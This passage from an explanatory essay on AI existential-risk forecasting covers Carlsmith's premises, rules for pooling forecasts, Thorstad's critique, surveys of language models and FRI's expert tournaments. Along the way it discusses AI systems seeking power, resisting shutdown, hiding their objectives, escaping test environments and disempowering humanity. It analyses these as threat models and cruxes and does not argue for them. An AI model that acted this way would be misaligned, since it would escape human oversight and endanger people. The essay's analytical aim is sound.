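| Average the two totals | 26.6% | The chance of catastrophe if one expert is right about everything and you can't tell which |
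| Average the answers to each premise, then multiply | 4.7% | The chance of catastrophe if each expert is equally likely to be right on each premise separately |
| Geometric mean of the totals | 2.0% | The midpoint between the totals on a logarithmic scale |
| Geometric mean of the odds of the totals | 2.8% | A compromise between two opinions, with equal weight on each expert's log-odds |

The gap between 26.6% and 4.7% comes entirely from correlation. The first figure is correct if a high answer for one input always comes with high answers for the others, and the second is correct if the answers are independent. Someone who thinks these two cases are equally likely should use the average, about 15.6%.

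The 2.0% is not a usable probability as it stands, because the same method gives a 68.4% chance of avoiding catastrophe, and the two figures add up to only 70.4%. Scaling both up to total 100% gives 2.8% for catastrophe. *Aggregating forecasts* explains that a rescaled geometric mean of probabilities is the same as the geometric mean of the odds.

When a decision depends on the expected loss, the 26.6% is usually the right figure. Two people who differ in the same direction on all six premises probably have different pictures of the world, and either could be right. A government deciding how much to spend on prevention shouldn't act as though the risk were 2% when there is an even chance that it is 53%.

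A reader of Bates's essay made the point with a bet. Your chance of winning is either 1% or 49%, with equal probability. You gain $80 if you win and lose $20 if you don't. The average chance of winning is 25%, so the bet gains $5 on average and is worth taking. If you use the geometric mean of the odds instead, your chance comes out at about 9%, and the bet would appear to lose $11 on average.

In reply, Bates expressed only a weak preference for the geometric mean and said the distribution mattered more than any single figure. Bates gave the example of a house with a 10% chance of catching fire each year. The chance is 50% if a careless electrician did the wiring and 1% if not. The 10% may be enough to set the price of insurance, but the owner would do better to find out who did the wiring, because the house would need rewiring only if the electrician was careless. For AI, Bates thought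 it was most useful to find out whether people could stop a misaligned system from disempowering humanity, because the answer most strongly distinguished the low-risk simulations from the high-risk ones.

That advice is sensible, but the survey can't show how likely the low-risk world is. Two respondents may both say 50%, one because the outcome seems to depend on luck and the other because he or she thinks alignment is either very easy or nearly impossible. Only the second thinks research could reveal which kind of world we live in. The simulation measures how much people disagree, so finding half of its forecasts below 3% doesn't mean that half of the possible worlds are that safe.

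### Choosing a rule for pooling forecasts

The rule also matters when people forecast a single event with no premises. *Average probabilities, not log odds* discusses a case where one expert gives an event a 1% chance, another gives it 10%, and you don't know which to trust. The average of the two probabilities is 5.5%. Taking the geometric mean of the odds, which is equivalent to averaging their logarithms (the log-odds), gives 3.2%.

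One argument for pooling log-odds is that it fits well with how people should update on evidence. Suppose the two experts see evidence that is four times as likely if the event is going to happen as if it isn't. The first should move from 1% to 3.9%, and the second from 10% to 30.8%. Pooling their log-odds gives 11.8% whether you combine the forecasts before or after the update. Averaging their probabilities gives 18.9% if you combine them before the update and 17.3% if you combine them after.

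This is less of a problem for averaging than it seems. The second expert thought the event, and therefore the evidence, more likely, so you should trust that expert slightly more after seeing the evidence. If the evidence had an 80% chance of appearing if the event was going to happen and a 20% chance otherwise, the second expert's weight should rise from 50% to about 56%, and the later average is then also 18.9%. Keeping the weights equal makes sense only if a good prediction is no evidence of being the better forecaster.

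Forecasting data provide stronger support for averaging log-odds. Two large comparisons found that this method, which is equivalent to taking the geometric mean of the odds, was more accurate than either the average probability or the median. *Aggregating forecasts* cites work by Satopää and colleagues as the empirical evidence for it. Some experiments from 1978 found little difference between averaging probabilities and averaging log-odds, possibly because the forecasts were in a range where the two methods give similar results.

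Satopää and colleagues also found that pooled forecasts improved when they multiplied the average log-odds by a factor of about 1.2 to 3.9, which pushes the result further from 50%. The usual explanation is that forecasters know different things, so the group has more evidence than any one member. With a factor of 2, the 2.8% in the example above would fall below 0.1%. This adjustment would be hard to justify for Carlsmith's reviewers, who had all read the same report and had no private evidence about what will happen this century.

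The main weakness of averaging log-odds is that the result is sensitive to very small probabilities. If one surveyor says a building has a 50% chance of collapsing tonight and another says one in 10 trillion, the geometric mean of the odds is about one in 3 million, yet few people would be willing to sleep there. In Bates's survey, dropping the highest and lowest tenth of the answers to each question raised the headline estimate from 1.6% to about 7%.

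The choice of rule can greatly change the combined estimate. For the twelve reviewers of Carlsmith's report, the mean of their totals is about 17%, the median is 2.8%, and the geometric mean of the odds is about 1.3%, counting the answer "below 0.001%" as 0.001%. Without Thorstad's 0.00002%, the geometric mean would rise to 3.4%, but the mean would rise only to 18%. Leaving out Soares instead would lower the mean to 11% and the geometric mean to 0.8%. The forecasting tests can't settle which rule to use here, because they rely on questions whose answers are now known.

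## When are the elicited numbers arbitrary?

Every pooling rule takes the individual answers as given. But suppose someone who put premise 3 at 40% could just as easily have said 20% or 70%, without believing anything different about AI. No way of combining such answers would make the total informative. MTAIR listed the reliability of elicitation among its meta-uncertainties, which are reasons to distrust a model as a whole. A reader can also check each input separately by asking four questions:

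- Precision: would two people who read the claim take it to mean the same thing?
- Stability: would one person give about the same answer if the wording changed but the meaning did not?
- Scoring: will anyone ever be able to find out whether the claim is true?
- Evidence: can the person name a finding that would change the answer, and say roughly by how much?

A number can fail some of these tests and still be reasonable. For instance, the chance that our galaxy contains an even number of stars is 50%, although nobody will ever count them. But when an answer fails all four, it may reflect little more than the mood of the person who gave it. Carlsmith's total moved between about 1% and 10% partly for that reason.

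### What counts as "much harder"?

Carlsmith's premise 3 compares the difficulty of building aligned and misaligned systems, but "much harder" has no unit. Suppose someone thinks there is a 30% chance that alignment will add less than a tenth to the cost of an APS system, a 30% chance that it will add more than that without doubling the cost, and a 40% chance that it will more than double it. This person should answer 70% if "much harder" means at least a tenth more expensive, and 40% if it means at least twice as expensive.

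Putting 70% into Carlsmith's calculation raises the total from 5.1% to 9.0%. But someone who uses the looser meaning should also lower the later answers, because in the extra cases alignment takes fairly few resources and more developers would commit them. The total would then rise much less. Vague wording therefore distorts one careful person's total less than it distorts a comparison of several people's answers to the same premise.

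"Strong incentives" in premise 2 has a similar problem, which Carlsmith's broad use of "incentives" makes worse. Someone who forgets his example of the flammable tables may ask whether companies will specifically want systems that plan, and give a lower probability than someone who asks whether such systems will be the cheapest way to get something else. The reviewers' answers ranged from 20% to 90%, and we can't tell from the figures alone how much of that range comes from different readings.

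Sharpening a definition can change the claim itself. In his answers to Open Philanthropy's *Alignment report reviewer questions*, which Carlsmith annotated, Ben Garfinkel suggested defining an APS system as one that can accurately predict that certain actions would probably give it great and lasting power over its users. Carlsmith objected that this would include systems that produce plans without pursuing anything. He had also deliberately defined advanced capability by the standards of today's world, so that such systems might still fail to gain power in a future with better defenses. Garfinkel's definition would require different probabilities for premise 1 and for the premises about whether the systems succeed.

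Garfinkel found it harder to assign a probability to premise 5 because he was unsure what a world of "permanent disempowerment" would look like. He asked whether it would include the world of economist Robin Hanson's book *The Age of Em*, in which emulations of human brains run the economy. Carlsmith replied that this depends on whether the emulations count as human and on how far people intended the change. He would call it an edge case if the emulations took over through a series of voluntary trades but most humans, on reflection, would not have wanted the result. Gradual disempowerment might look much like this, so the edge case could be one of the more likely outcomes.

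Premise 4 is clearer because it specifies how much damage to look for, $1 trillion. People could still argue over whether the damage came from misaligned power-seeking, an ordinary mistake or someone's misuse of the system.

### How much the wording matters

AI Impacts, a research group that surveys AI researchers, has asked about catastrophe in more than one way. Its 2023 survey, published in 2025, included a general question about the probability that future AI advances will cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species." *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026) reports that the 1,321 answers had a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. When AI Impacts asked about the same outcome resulting from human inability to control future advanced AI systems, the median was 10%.

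The second version covers only some of the futures in the first, so giving it a higher probability is inconsistent. Naming a cause probably made the outcome easier to imagine, much as people assign a higher total probability to a set of diagnoses when each one is listed. Fewer people answered the second version, so some of the gap could also come from differences in who responded.

If a change of wording doubled someone's answer to premise 5, it would double the total too. But respondents disagreed by much more than a factor of two. The middle 90% of answers to the general question ran from 0% to 70%, and no plausible rewording would explain all of that range.

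Answers to questions about capability may be more sensitive to exactly what is asked. The 2017 survey that Carlsmith cites had a much lower median probability for full automation of labor than for machines doing every task better and more cheaply, and the superforecasters thought APS systems by 2070 twice as likely as AGI. The estimate for premise 1 therefore depends a good deal on which milestone people forecast, though the large number of forecasts of AI progress can make the premise look solid.

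Carlsmith's own rewordings can't show whether the wording of the premises affects the estimates, because he already knew his totals. To test this, researchers would need to give different versions of "much harder" or "strong incentives" to people who had not seen his numbers.

### The same question put to 241 language models

Kauk asked language models the general question from the 2023 survey, word for word. He started with the models available through OpenRouter, a platform that gives access to many developers' systems, and removed duplicates and models built for narrow purposes such as coding or translation. On November 6, 2026, he queried each remaining model five times at every reasoning setting it offered, without web access. Each answer had to include a probability, a 90% interval, the most likely of four causes and a short explanation. The final analysis covers 241 models from 33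 developers.

The models' median estimate was 10.0%, and the middle 90% of models gave between 3.5% and 15.8%. The standard deviation was 4.6 percentage points, compared with 23.0 for the human researchers. In 88% of the answers, the most likely cause was loss of control over AI.

Developers train their models on much of the same text, which probably includes this survey question and its published results, so the models' agreement is not equivalent to agreement among 241 experts. Kauk found that 18% of the explanations mentioned surveys, experts, forecasters or similar sources. He thinks the answers plausibly reflect an average of what people have written, shaped by the way developers align their models. If so, the answers mostly repeat human estimates already in the debate.

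A standard formula gives the number of independent estimates that would be worth as much as a group of equally reliable but correlated ones:

effective number = N ÷ (1 + (N − 1) × r)

If the errors of the 241 models had an average correlation of 0.5, their estimates would be worth about two independent ones (241 ÷ (1 + 240 × 0.5)). Even at a correlation of 0.1, they would be worth fewer than ten. Nobody can measure this correlation, because that would require knowing the correct answer. The narrow spread of the estimates doesn't reveal it either, since a mistake shared by all the models wouldn't make their estimates differ.

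The models released from March 5, 2026, onward agreed with one another more closely than earlier ones did, with a standard deviation of 3.4 points instead of 5.5. They may be better informed, but Kauk notes that they may also share more training data or similar alignment methods.

Kauk used only one English prompt, so his study gives more evidence about the effect of repeating a question than about the effect of rewording it. In single runs, 54% of the variation in the estimates came from lasting differences between models and settings, and the rest came from asking the same model again. Averaging five runs raised the first share to 85%, which makes the averages quite repeatable but not necessarily accurate.

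Kauk found some patterns that simple copying would not obviously produce. The estimate for a typical model rose from 7.0% at a price of $0.03 per million input tokens to 13.2% at $16, and more expensive models tend to be more capable. Giving models more time to reason barely changed their estimates but raised the upper end of their intervals. He suggests testing whether the estimates follow measured capabilities, and whether they stay the same if developers leave published estimates out of the training data. Until someone runs those tests, the 10% is weak evidence about the risk.

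### Conditions that may never arise

A conditional forecast can be scored only if its conditions come true. Carlsmith's 2021 credences imply only a 13.5% chance that the conditions for premise 5 hold, so we will probably never learn whether his 40% estimate for that premise was good.

Even if the conditions did hold, a single outcome would be only weak evidence of who had the better judgment, which is why forecasting tournaments score people on many questions. Carlsmith gave premise 4 a probability of 65%, and the superforecasters' final median was 25%. Damage above $1 trillion would favor Carlsmith's figure by 2.6 to 1 (65 ÷ 25), and less damage would favor the superforecasters' by about 2.1 to 1 (75 ÷ 35). If humanity permanently lost power, there might be nobody able to score the forecasts.

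Vague wording makes premises hard to judge even when their conditions are likely to hold. In 2070, two people could agree on everything developers had built and what it had cost, and still disagree about whether alignment had been "much harder." Premise 6 is even harder to judge because it depends on what makes a future valuable.

Forecasters could instead answer questions that resolve sooner, such as whether an AI system will cause $1 billion of damage through misaligned behavior by 2030. That would give them a track record, but they would still have to judge how much a billion-dollar incident changes the chance of a trillion-dollar one.

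### What would change the answer

A probability that rests on reasons should respond to evidence. Take the 40% for premise 3 and imagine a future test that reliably detects when an AI system is hiding its objectives. Someone might think that researchers have a 50% chance of developing such a test, and that premise 3 would then be 25% likely, or 55% likely if they fail. The two cases average to the original figure:

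(0.5 × 0.25) + (0.5 × 0.55) = 0.40

Another person might say 40% whether or not researchers succeed, and stay at 40% for every other finding suggested. It would be hard to say what that estimate was based on. A forecaster could write down in advance what probability they would give after each possible finding, which would also make later revisions easier to understand. Such a record would have helped readers understand Carlsmith's unexplained move from about 5% to over 10%.

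Some evidence also supports one premise while weakening another. If an AI system broke out of a test environment and stole money, that would be a reason to raise the probability of premise 4. It might also frighten governments into stricter controls, which would be a reason to lower the probability of premise 5. Soares and the superforecasters disagree about how well people would respond, so their estimates could move further apart even if both updated sensibly on the same incident.

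### Could a formal model supply the evidence?

Kovarik, van Merwijk and Mattsson (2024), in *Extinction Risks from AI*, ask what kind of theoretical model could test an argument that AI will cause extinction. They examine the weak version of "Extinction-level Goodhart's Law", the claim that almost any goal specification would lead to human extinction if an AI pursued it to the extreme. They take no position on whether the claim is true.

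They explain their method with the example of a rocket. Alice points it straight at the Moon, and Bob objects that it will miss because the Moon will have moved before it arrives. A model with a stationary Moon can't be used to test Bob's objection, however accurate it is otherwise. A model in which the Moon moves but has no diameter is also inadequate, though that flaw is easier to overlook. The modeler can therefore use each step of an argument to identify something that the model has to contain.

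| Step in the argument for extinction | What the model must contain | Example that falls short |
|---|---|---|
| People can't fully specify what they value | Concepts such as "human" and "harm" that are not basic building blocks | A model with two actions labeled "help" and "harm" |
| A wrong goal gives an AI reasons to disrupt its environment | An environment in which the AI can change or dismantle almost anything | Virtual conference software full of inert objects |
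| Extreme disruption kills everyone | Outcomes that represent human extinction | A boat-racing game in which the worst outcome is a crash |
| Restrictions fail against a powerful enough AI | At least one way around them, such as manipulating others or making copies of itself | A hypothetical model of Earth built in the game Minecraft |

The modeler must also have at least tried to represent reality, which rules out making up a number for the Moon's speed. These conditions are necessary but may not be sufficient.

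A rigorous result also requires that excellent experts can find nearly the best strategy for each goal the AI might have, and prove that it is nearly the best. They can do this for simple toy problems and some forms of poker. The real world and a perfect simulation of it contain everything in the table, but experts can't do this for either. Each item in the table makes a model more complicated, so Kovarik and colleagues suspect that any model with all of them would be too hard to solve.

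Directly testing whether AI would cause extinction would mean risking extinction, and even indirect tests may require people to build increasingly powerful AI. Kovarik and colleagues conclude that current scientific methods might be unable to determine whether the danger is real.

They haven't proved that no manageable model exists, and they allow that researchers might split the problem into smaller parts to study separately. Their claim is also about unlimited optimization, while Carlsmith's premises are about systems that people might build by 2070. Experiments with weaker systems can still provide some evidence about whether developers can detect deception or limit what a system does. But a theorem is unlikely to turn the 40% for premise 3 into a calculated figure, because a model simple enough to solve may leave out what it was supposed to test.

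### Thorstad's case against two premises

Thorstad focuses on premises 3 and 4, which he calls Alignment Difficulty and Power-Seeking. He argues that the leading defenses of both need a strong form of instrumental convergence, which he considers unproven. Power-Seeking relies on the idea that power is useful for many goals, and Alignment Difficulty on the idea that it is hard to find useful goals that power would not help achieve.

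Thorstad accepts that developers will often get a system's goals slightly wrong. A system that slightly overvalued people drinking green tea would be misaligned in that sense, but hardly a threat. A dangerous system would have to care far too little about disempowering people, or value something else so highly that it outweighed the harm. He doesn't think the usual examples show misalignment of this kind. In one, a system meant to minimize the number of visibly unwatered tomatoes put a bucket over its head. In another, a system trained to open chests with keys began to collect keys and ignore the chests. These were simple systems, and he expects more capable ones with broader training to make fewer such mistakes.

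Thorstad asked GPT-4o to imagine that it was a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible. GPT-4o rejected his suggestion of giving everyone tumors to speed up the research. This shows that the model could recognize a bad interpretation of its instructions, but it is weak evidence of what a powerful system would do. Thorstad himself writes that a system planning to disempower humans would gain nothing by telling them.

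He also examines a 2021 mathematical argument by Alexander Turner and colleagues. In their example, an agent can enter one of two rooms or a permanent shutdown state. The rooms offer more possible futures, so the agent does better by avoiding shutdown under most ways of assigning rewards to the states. In a simplified version, each room has three states, and only one of the seven states, including shutdown, carries a reward. The agent then avoids shutdown in six of the seven possible placements of the reward, or 86% of them.

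Thorstad replaces the shutdown state with "Dreamland," a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that the agent can never leave. If Dreamland has 60 states, 60 of the 66 possible placements (91%) lead the agent into it. By the original argument's reasoning, most agents would then choose to be harmless forever. A sophisticated agent might treat Dreamland as just another form of shutdown, but then the number of states was never a good guide to what the agent would do, which also undermines the original argument. The result fails the stability test because it depends on how many states the modeler uses to describe being switched off.

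The 86% is not the probability that a real system will resist shutdown either. A real agent has particular values, and training does not select them at random from all the possible arrangements. Even an agent that resists shutdown might not need or want to disempower humanity. The example also lacks most of what Kovarik and colleagues require, since it has no outcome that represents extinction and the agent can't dismantle its surroundings.

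### From missing support to a lower number

Thorstad does not turn these objections into new probabilities for the premises. In a comment on the Effective Altruism Forum, he explains that when he calls arguments inconclusive, he wants readers to decide for themselves how weak the arguments are and what probabilities to assign. That is reasonable for a paper about whether a claim has been established, but it leaves open how much readers who agree with him should change their estimates.

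The answer depends on how much the rejected arguments had raised the person's odds on premise 3. A probability of 40% corresponds to odds of 2 to 3. If the arguments for instrumental convergence had doubled the odds, rejecting them would leave odds of 1 to 3, or 25%. If they had quadrupled the odds, the probability would fall to 14%. With Carlsmith's other credences unchanged, the total would fall from 5.1% to 3.2% in the first case and 1.8% in the second. It would fall further if the person also lowered their credence in premise 4, which Thorstad thinks has the same weakness.

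In his review of the report, Thorstad put premise 3 at 0.1%. Someone starting from 40% could reach 0.1% by discarding arguments only if those arguments had multiplied the odds by more than 600. Otherwise, they would need positive evidence that alignment will be manageable, or would need to have considered the premise very unlikely before hearing any arguments. Thorstad may well have considered it very unlikely from the start, since he says that a claim this strong needs an equally strong argument. A defender could answer that nobody has experience with systems more capable than humans, and that 0.1% is a strong claim too.

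### The defense of rough numbers

In its review form, Open Philanthropy describes some of the claims as imprecisely operationalized and asks only for "a loose sense" of how the reviewer regards them, but it still prefers rough probabilities to words such as "plausible" or "significant risk." A reviewer who writes "plausible" has the same doubts about what "much harder" means as one who writes 40%, but tells the reader less about what they believe. For example, Garfinkel and Kokotajlo could both truthfully have said that a catastrophe was possible, although Garfinkel's total was 0.4% and Kokotajlo's was 65%.

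Numbers also make some mistakes visible. One superforecaster's total was higher than their answer to premise 6, which nobody could have noticed if both had been described as "unlikely." One question on the form, quoted in *Reviews of "Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?"*, was whether the product of a person's answers differs from the estimate they would have given directly, and in which direction. Because Carlsmith gave a figure for each premise, readers persuaded by Thorstad can also work out how their change of mind affects the total.

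This is a good argument against going back to vague words, but it doesn't show that 40% is a better estimate than 30%. Numbers also have a drawback that words mostly avoid, because other people can copy them. Some reviewers may have copied Carlsmith's 80% for premise 2, and language models may now be repeating published estimates on a much larger scale.

Giving a range avoids some of the false precision. Someone who could equally well have said 20% or 70% for premise 3 should report that range. With Carlsmith's other credences, the total would then run from 2.6% to 9.0%, which is still narrow enough to distinguish this person's estimate from both Thorstad's and Soares's.

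### Which premises pass

| Premise | Precision | Stability | Scoring | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. APS systems feasible | Partly; people disagree about what planning is | Weak; similar milestones get very different answers | Mostly, by 2070 | Yes, from progress in AI |
| 2. Strong incentives | No | Untested | Partly, from what companies build | Yes, from whether planning systems outperform narrow ones |
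| 3. Alignment much harder | No | Untested | Not as worded | Partly, from weaker systems |
| 4. Over $1 trillion of damage | Mostly | Changes with the threshold, but predictably | Yes, if the earlier premises hold | Yes, from smaller incidents |
| 5. Permanent disempowerment | Clear in extreme cases only | Doubtful; related questions are sensitive to wording | Hardly | Partly, but people read incidents differently |
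| 6. Existential catastrophe | No | Untested | No | Mostly from ethical argument |

Premises 1 and 4 do best, although neither passes every test. Premises 3 and 5 do much worse. These two also lower Carlsmith's estimate the most and account for much of the disagreement among reviewers, so the overall estimate is most sensitive to the answers that are hardest to check.

Premise 3 would be easier to fix than Premise 5. It could be reworded to say that developing an aligned APS system will cost at least twice as much as developing a misaligned one that companies would still want to use. People would then know what they were estimating, and accountants could check it at least roughly once both kinds of system existed. The difficulty with Premise 5 is that "permanent" refers to a future nobody can observe in advance. A forecaster could estimate whether humans will regain control within ten years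 of losing it, but would still have to guess what happens after that.

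## Have the models shown why people disagree?

Splitting an argument into premises might show where people disagree, even if the totals deserve little weight. Among Carlsmith's reviewers, premises 3 and 5 accounted for much of the spread. But we can know that two people gave 75% and 15% for the same premise without knowing why they differ or what evidence would bring them closer. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) has studied these questions by having people with opposing views argue for weeks and say which future events would change their minds.

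### The 2022 tournament

FRI ran its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. Hadshar, who helped write up the results, describes a four-stage process of forecasting and discussion among 80 superforecasters and 89 experts. The median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%.

*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) reports that neither group persuaded the other much, although they worked together and had incentives to share persuasive arguments. The experts also gave higher probabilities of extinction from nuclear weapons and biological threats than the other group did, so part of the disagreement about AI may come from a general difference in outlook, but the gap was much larger for AI.

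Some readers thought the superforecasters lacked time to absorb the arguments because they had a dozen other questions to answer. Others suspected that the experts rarely talked to thoughtful skeptics. FRI designed a second study to test both explanations.

### Eight weeks of argument

The second study, held in April and May 2023, was an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to find evidence that would change their minds. Each side had eleven people. The skeptics were nine superforecasters and two domain experts who had given AI extinction less than 1% in the tournament and explained their forecasts well. The concerned group were AI safety researchers and generalist researchers whom FRI expected to give more than 10%. FRI began looking for them with recommendations from staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the study. Since FRI chose people for their disagreement,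 the size of the gap doesn't show how divided experts are in general.

The median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31. Participants read background material, debated on a forum and held one-on-one calls every two weeks, in which each had to summarize the other's view. Their estimates of existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 hardly changed.

| | Skeptics | Concerned |
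|---|---|---|
| Median at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
| Median at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
| Mean at the start | 0.54% | 28.4% |
| Mean at the end | 0.46% | 23.8% |
| Range at the end | 0.0001% to 2% | 2.4% to 55% |

Six concerned participants lowered their estimates and none raised them. Three of the six said they did so because policymakers and the public had begun to pay more attention to AI risk after the release of GPT-4. Much of the small convergence therefore came from outside events rather than the skeptics' arguments.

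The study defined existential catastrophe more narrowly than Carlsmith does. It counted only human extinction or a collapse that kept the world economy below $1 trillion a year, or the population below one million, for at least a million years. It would not count a future in which AI systems permanently ruled billions of comfortable people. One concerned participant lowered their estimate because they now thought such a takeover more likely than extinction or collapse. But the strict definition explains only part of the gap. When FRI asked about AI killing more than 60% of humanity within five years, the two groups' medians were 32% and 1%.

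Misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the gap either. In a final survey, each group could list most of the other's main arguments. But a reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* noticed that the skeptics had left out the argument that survival requires many things to go right. One concerned participant called this reasoning "default-failure" and the skeptics' reasoning "default-success." The skeptics multiplied the probabilities of the steps needed for extinction, while the concerned group multiplied the probabilities of the steps needed for survival. The skeptics may have understood each of the concerned group's claims about AI without recognizing that the group counted unlisted futures as extinction, while they themselves counted them as survival.

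### Scoring a crux

Participants and staff came up with about 250 possible cruxes. FRI selected 33 for forecasts of about ten minutes and four for forecasts of about an hour. For each one, participants estimated how likely the event was and what their estimate of the risk would be if it happened. FRI then calculated what their estimate would be if it did not.

The "value of information" of a question is how much uncertainty a person expects its answer to remove. Rosenberg and colleagues' published figures match a standard measure of uncertainty from information theory:

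H(p) = −p × log₁₀(p) − (1 − p) × log₁₀(1 − p)

H is zero when a person is certain and highest, at about 0.30, when they say 50%. Rosenberg and colleagues give the example of Alice, who puts the chance of catastrophe at 20%. She thinks it 35% likely that by 2030 an AI system will show behavior aimed at copying itself and avoiding shutdown, and in that case she would raise her estimate to 28%. To be consistent, she must lower it to 15.7% otherwise, because (0.35 × 0.28) + (0.65 × 0.157) = 0.20. The calculation then has three steps:

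1. Her uncertainty now is H(0.20) = 0.2173.
2. Her expected uncertainty after learning the answer is 0.35 × H(0.28) + 0.65 × H(0.157), or 0.35 × 0.2575 + 0.65 × 0.1887 = 0.2128.
3. The value of information is the difference, 0.0045.

Knowing for certain whether AI would cause a catastrophe would remove all 0.2173, so the question is about 2.1% as informative as knowing the answer. This percentage makes it possible to compare people who start from very different estimates. Questions about dramatic but unlikely events score low. The skeptics would become much more worried if AI systems killed large and increasing numbers of people in two separate incidents by 2030, but they thought this so unlikely that the question about it scored close to zero.

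The table shows the median answers to some of the higher-scoring questions. For comparison, the unconditional medians were 25% and 0.1%.

| Event by 2030 | Concerned: chance of event | Concerned: risk if it happens | Skeptics: chance of event | Skeptics: risk if it happens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluators find that AI can replicate, acquire resources and evade shutdown | 25% | 25% | 1% | 1% |
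| At least three of five named alignment researchers halve their risk estimates | 20% | 6% | 3% | 0.1% |
| Experts agree on a theoretical solution to alignment | 5% | 2% | 5% | 0.1% |
| Major powers fight a declared war for a year | 11.5% | 40% | 2% | 0.2% |
| The median superforecaster gives AI extinction at least 5% | 30% | 28% | 5% | 1% |

Each group's most informative question was whether people like themselves would change their minds. Presumably they meant that their peers would have found good evidence, but we can't tell from the answer what that evidence would be. The median skeptic would not change their estimate if the alignment researchers became less worried, so this question would probably widen the gap. The two groups disagree both about AI and about whose judgment counts as evidence.

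Some popular topics made no difference for the median person in either group: whether US economic growth averaged 4% or more until 2030, whether AI wrote successful apps and academic articles, and whether the government required testing before deployment.

### Why the best crux closes so little of the gap

FRI also measured how much the answer to each question would narrow the disagreement between a skeptic and a concerned participant. The most effective question was whether METR (then called ARC Evals), which tests AI systems for dangerous capabilities, or a similar group would conclude that AI models could replicate on their own, acquire resources and avoid deactivation. Its answer would narrow the disagreement most for 49 of the 121 possible pairs.

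The pair with the median result for this question was Blake, a skeptic, and Yael, from the concerned group (both names are aliases).

| | Blake | Yael |
|---|---|---|
| Risk of catastrophe now | 0.20% | 22.9% |
| Chance that evaluators find these abilities | 15% | 31.5% |
| Risk if they do | 0.22% | 30.5% |
| Risk if they don't | 0.196% | 19.4% |

If AI were found to have these abilities, their gap would widen from 22.7 to about 30.3 percentage points. Otherwise, it would narrow to 19.2. Rosenberg and colleagues used the geometric mean of the odds to combine the two forecasts of the finding into a probability of 22%. On their logarithmic measure of disagreement, answering the question is expected to close 5.35% of the gap. A simple weighted average of the two possible gaps gives a similar result, a fall of about one percentage point.

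Even this modest result depends on whose forecast of the finding is right. With Yael's 31.5%, the expected gap stays at 22.7 points, because a consistent person's possible future estimates must average to their current one. With Blake's 15%, it falls to 20.9. The expected convergence comes from giving some weight to Blake's view that evaluators probably won't find these abilities. Most of it would come from concerned participants lowering their estimates after this good news.

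The concerned group also disagreed about what a positive finding would mean. Some would be more worried because dangerous AI had arrived sooner than expected, while others would be less worried because people had caught the problem in a test. The group's median estimate of the risk would therefore stay at 25%.

Probability theory also limits how much skeptics can expect to change their minds. Someone who puts the probability of catastrophe at 0.1% can't consistently expect more than a 10% chance of their estimate ever rising above 1%. Almost every near-term question therefore looks uninformative to someone with a very low estimate, even if the right evidence would change that estimate a lot.

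### Conditional trees

Another FRI project started with individual experts instead of a debate. A conditional tree is a simplified Bayesian network of questions, in which an answer to one changes the probabilities of later events. McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024), in *Conditional Trees*, describe how they built one about AI extinction:

1. They interviewed 21 experts on AI and existential risk and three superforecasters, and asked each for a probability that AI would reduce humanity to fewer than 5,000 people by 2100.
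2. They asked which events would greatly change that probability. Each event had to be at least 10% likely, sometimes on the assumption that an earlier event in the tree had happened.
3. They turned the answers into 75 questions with clear criteria and deadlines.
4. Eight superforecasters estimated the chance of each event and how each answer would change their estimate of extinction.
5. The researchers ranked the questions by value of information and combined the best ones into summary trees.

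They then compared 13 of their questions with ten of the most popular AI questions on two forecasting platforms. Nine of the 13 scored higher than all ten popular ones. These were the top five, with the best popular question for comparison:

| Question | Average share of the maximum value of information |
|---|---|
| By 2050, AI causes large-scale deaths and the response is ineffectual | 6.3% |
| By 2030, AI systems restrict many people's rights or access to essentials | 3.6% |
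| Revenue from deep learning by 2030 | 1.7% |
| By 2050, developers try to disable an expensive AI system after it seeks power | 1.6% |
| By 2030, pathogens that could cause extinction are feasible | 1.4% |
| Popular question: success of "superalignment" research | 0.3% |

The answer to the second question would be yes if, for example, AI systems froze assets affecting at least 1% of a country's population for over a year, or prevented at least 5% of voting-age citizens from taking part in a national election. These events would be much easier to check than the "permanent disempowerment" in Carlsmith's premise 5, though they are only early signs of it.

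Among questions due to resolve by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as the popular ones. But only eight people did the scoring, they made some of their forecasts very quickly, and the interviewers had looked for informative questions while the platforms had not. Most of the uncertainty also remained, since even the highest-scoring question had only about 6% of the value of learning whether extinction would happen.

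The superforecasters preferred questions about concrete harm, and the experts were more interested than the superforecasters in whether AI had been aligned. This resembles the pattern in the adversarial collaboration. However, the experts were all highly concerned about AI risk and the superforecasters were relatively skeptical, so McCaslin and colleagues can't tell whether the difference comes from the groups' views, training or forecasting skill.

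### A disagreement about timing

The two sides of the adversarial collaboration agreed much more about the long run. Both expected AI to outperform humans in more than 95% of economically relevant cognitive fields by 2100, with median probabilities of 90% for the skeptics and 88% for the concerned group. They also gave similar probabilities that AI would cause a very bad outcome in the next thousand years, a category that included extinction, a 50% fall in population and very low average well-being.

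| Period | Concerned | Skeptics |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| At any time in the next thousand years | 40% | 30% |

The skeptics' figures for the three periods add up to about 40% instead of 30%, which can happen because each figure is the median of a different set of answers.

The median concerned participant expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2045, while the median skeptic expected this in 2450. The skeptics thought that some important tasks would still need people and that robots would improve more slowly than software. The skeptics also gave a 20% chance that people would develop powerful AI by 2100 but not deploy it widely, compared with 4% in the concerned group.

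The groups disagree about how great the danger is as well as when it might arrive. The thousand-year question covers outcomes much milder than extinction. The concerned group gave a 12% chance that AI would intentionally cause extinction by 2100, while the skeptics gave 0.02%. But timing clearly accounts for some of the gap, and a single deadline such as 2070 makes it hard to tell a person who expects a catastrophe in 2150 from one who expects none.

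### Which claim is extraordinary?

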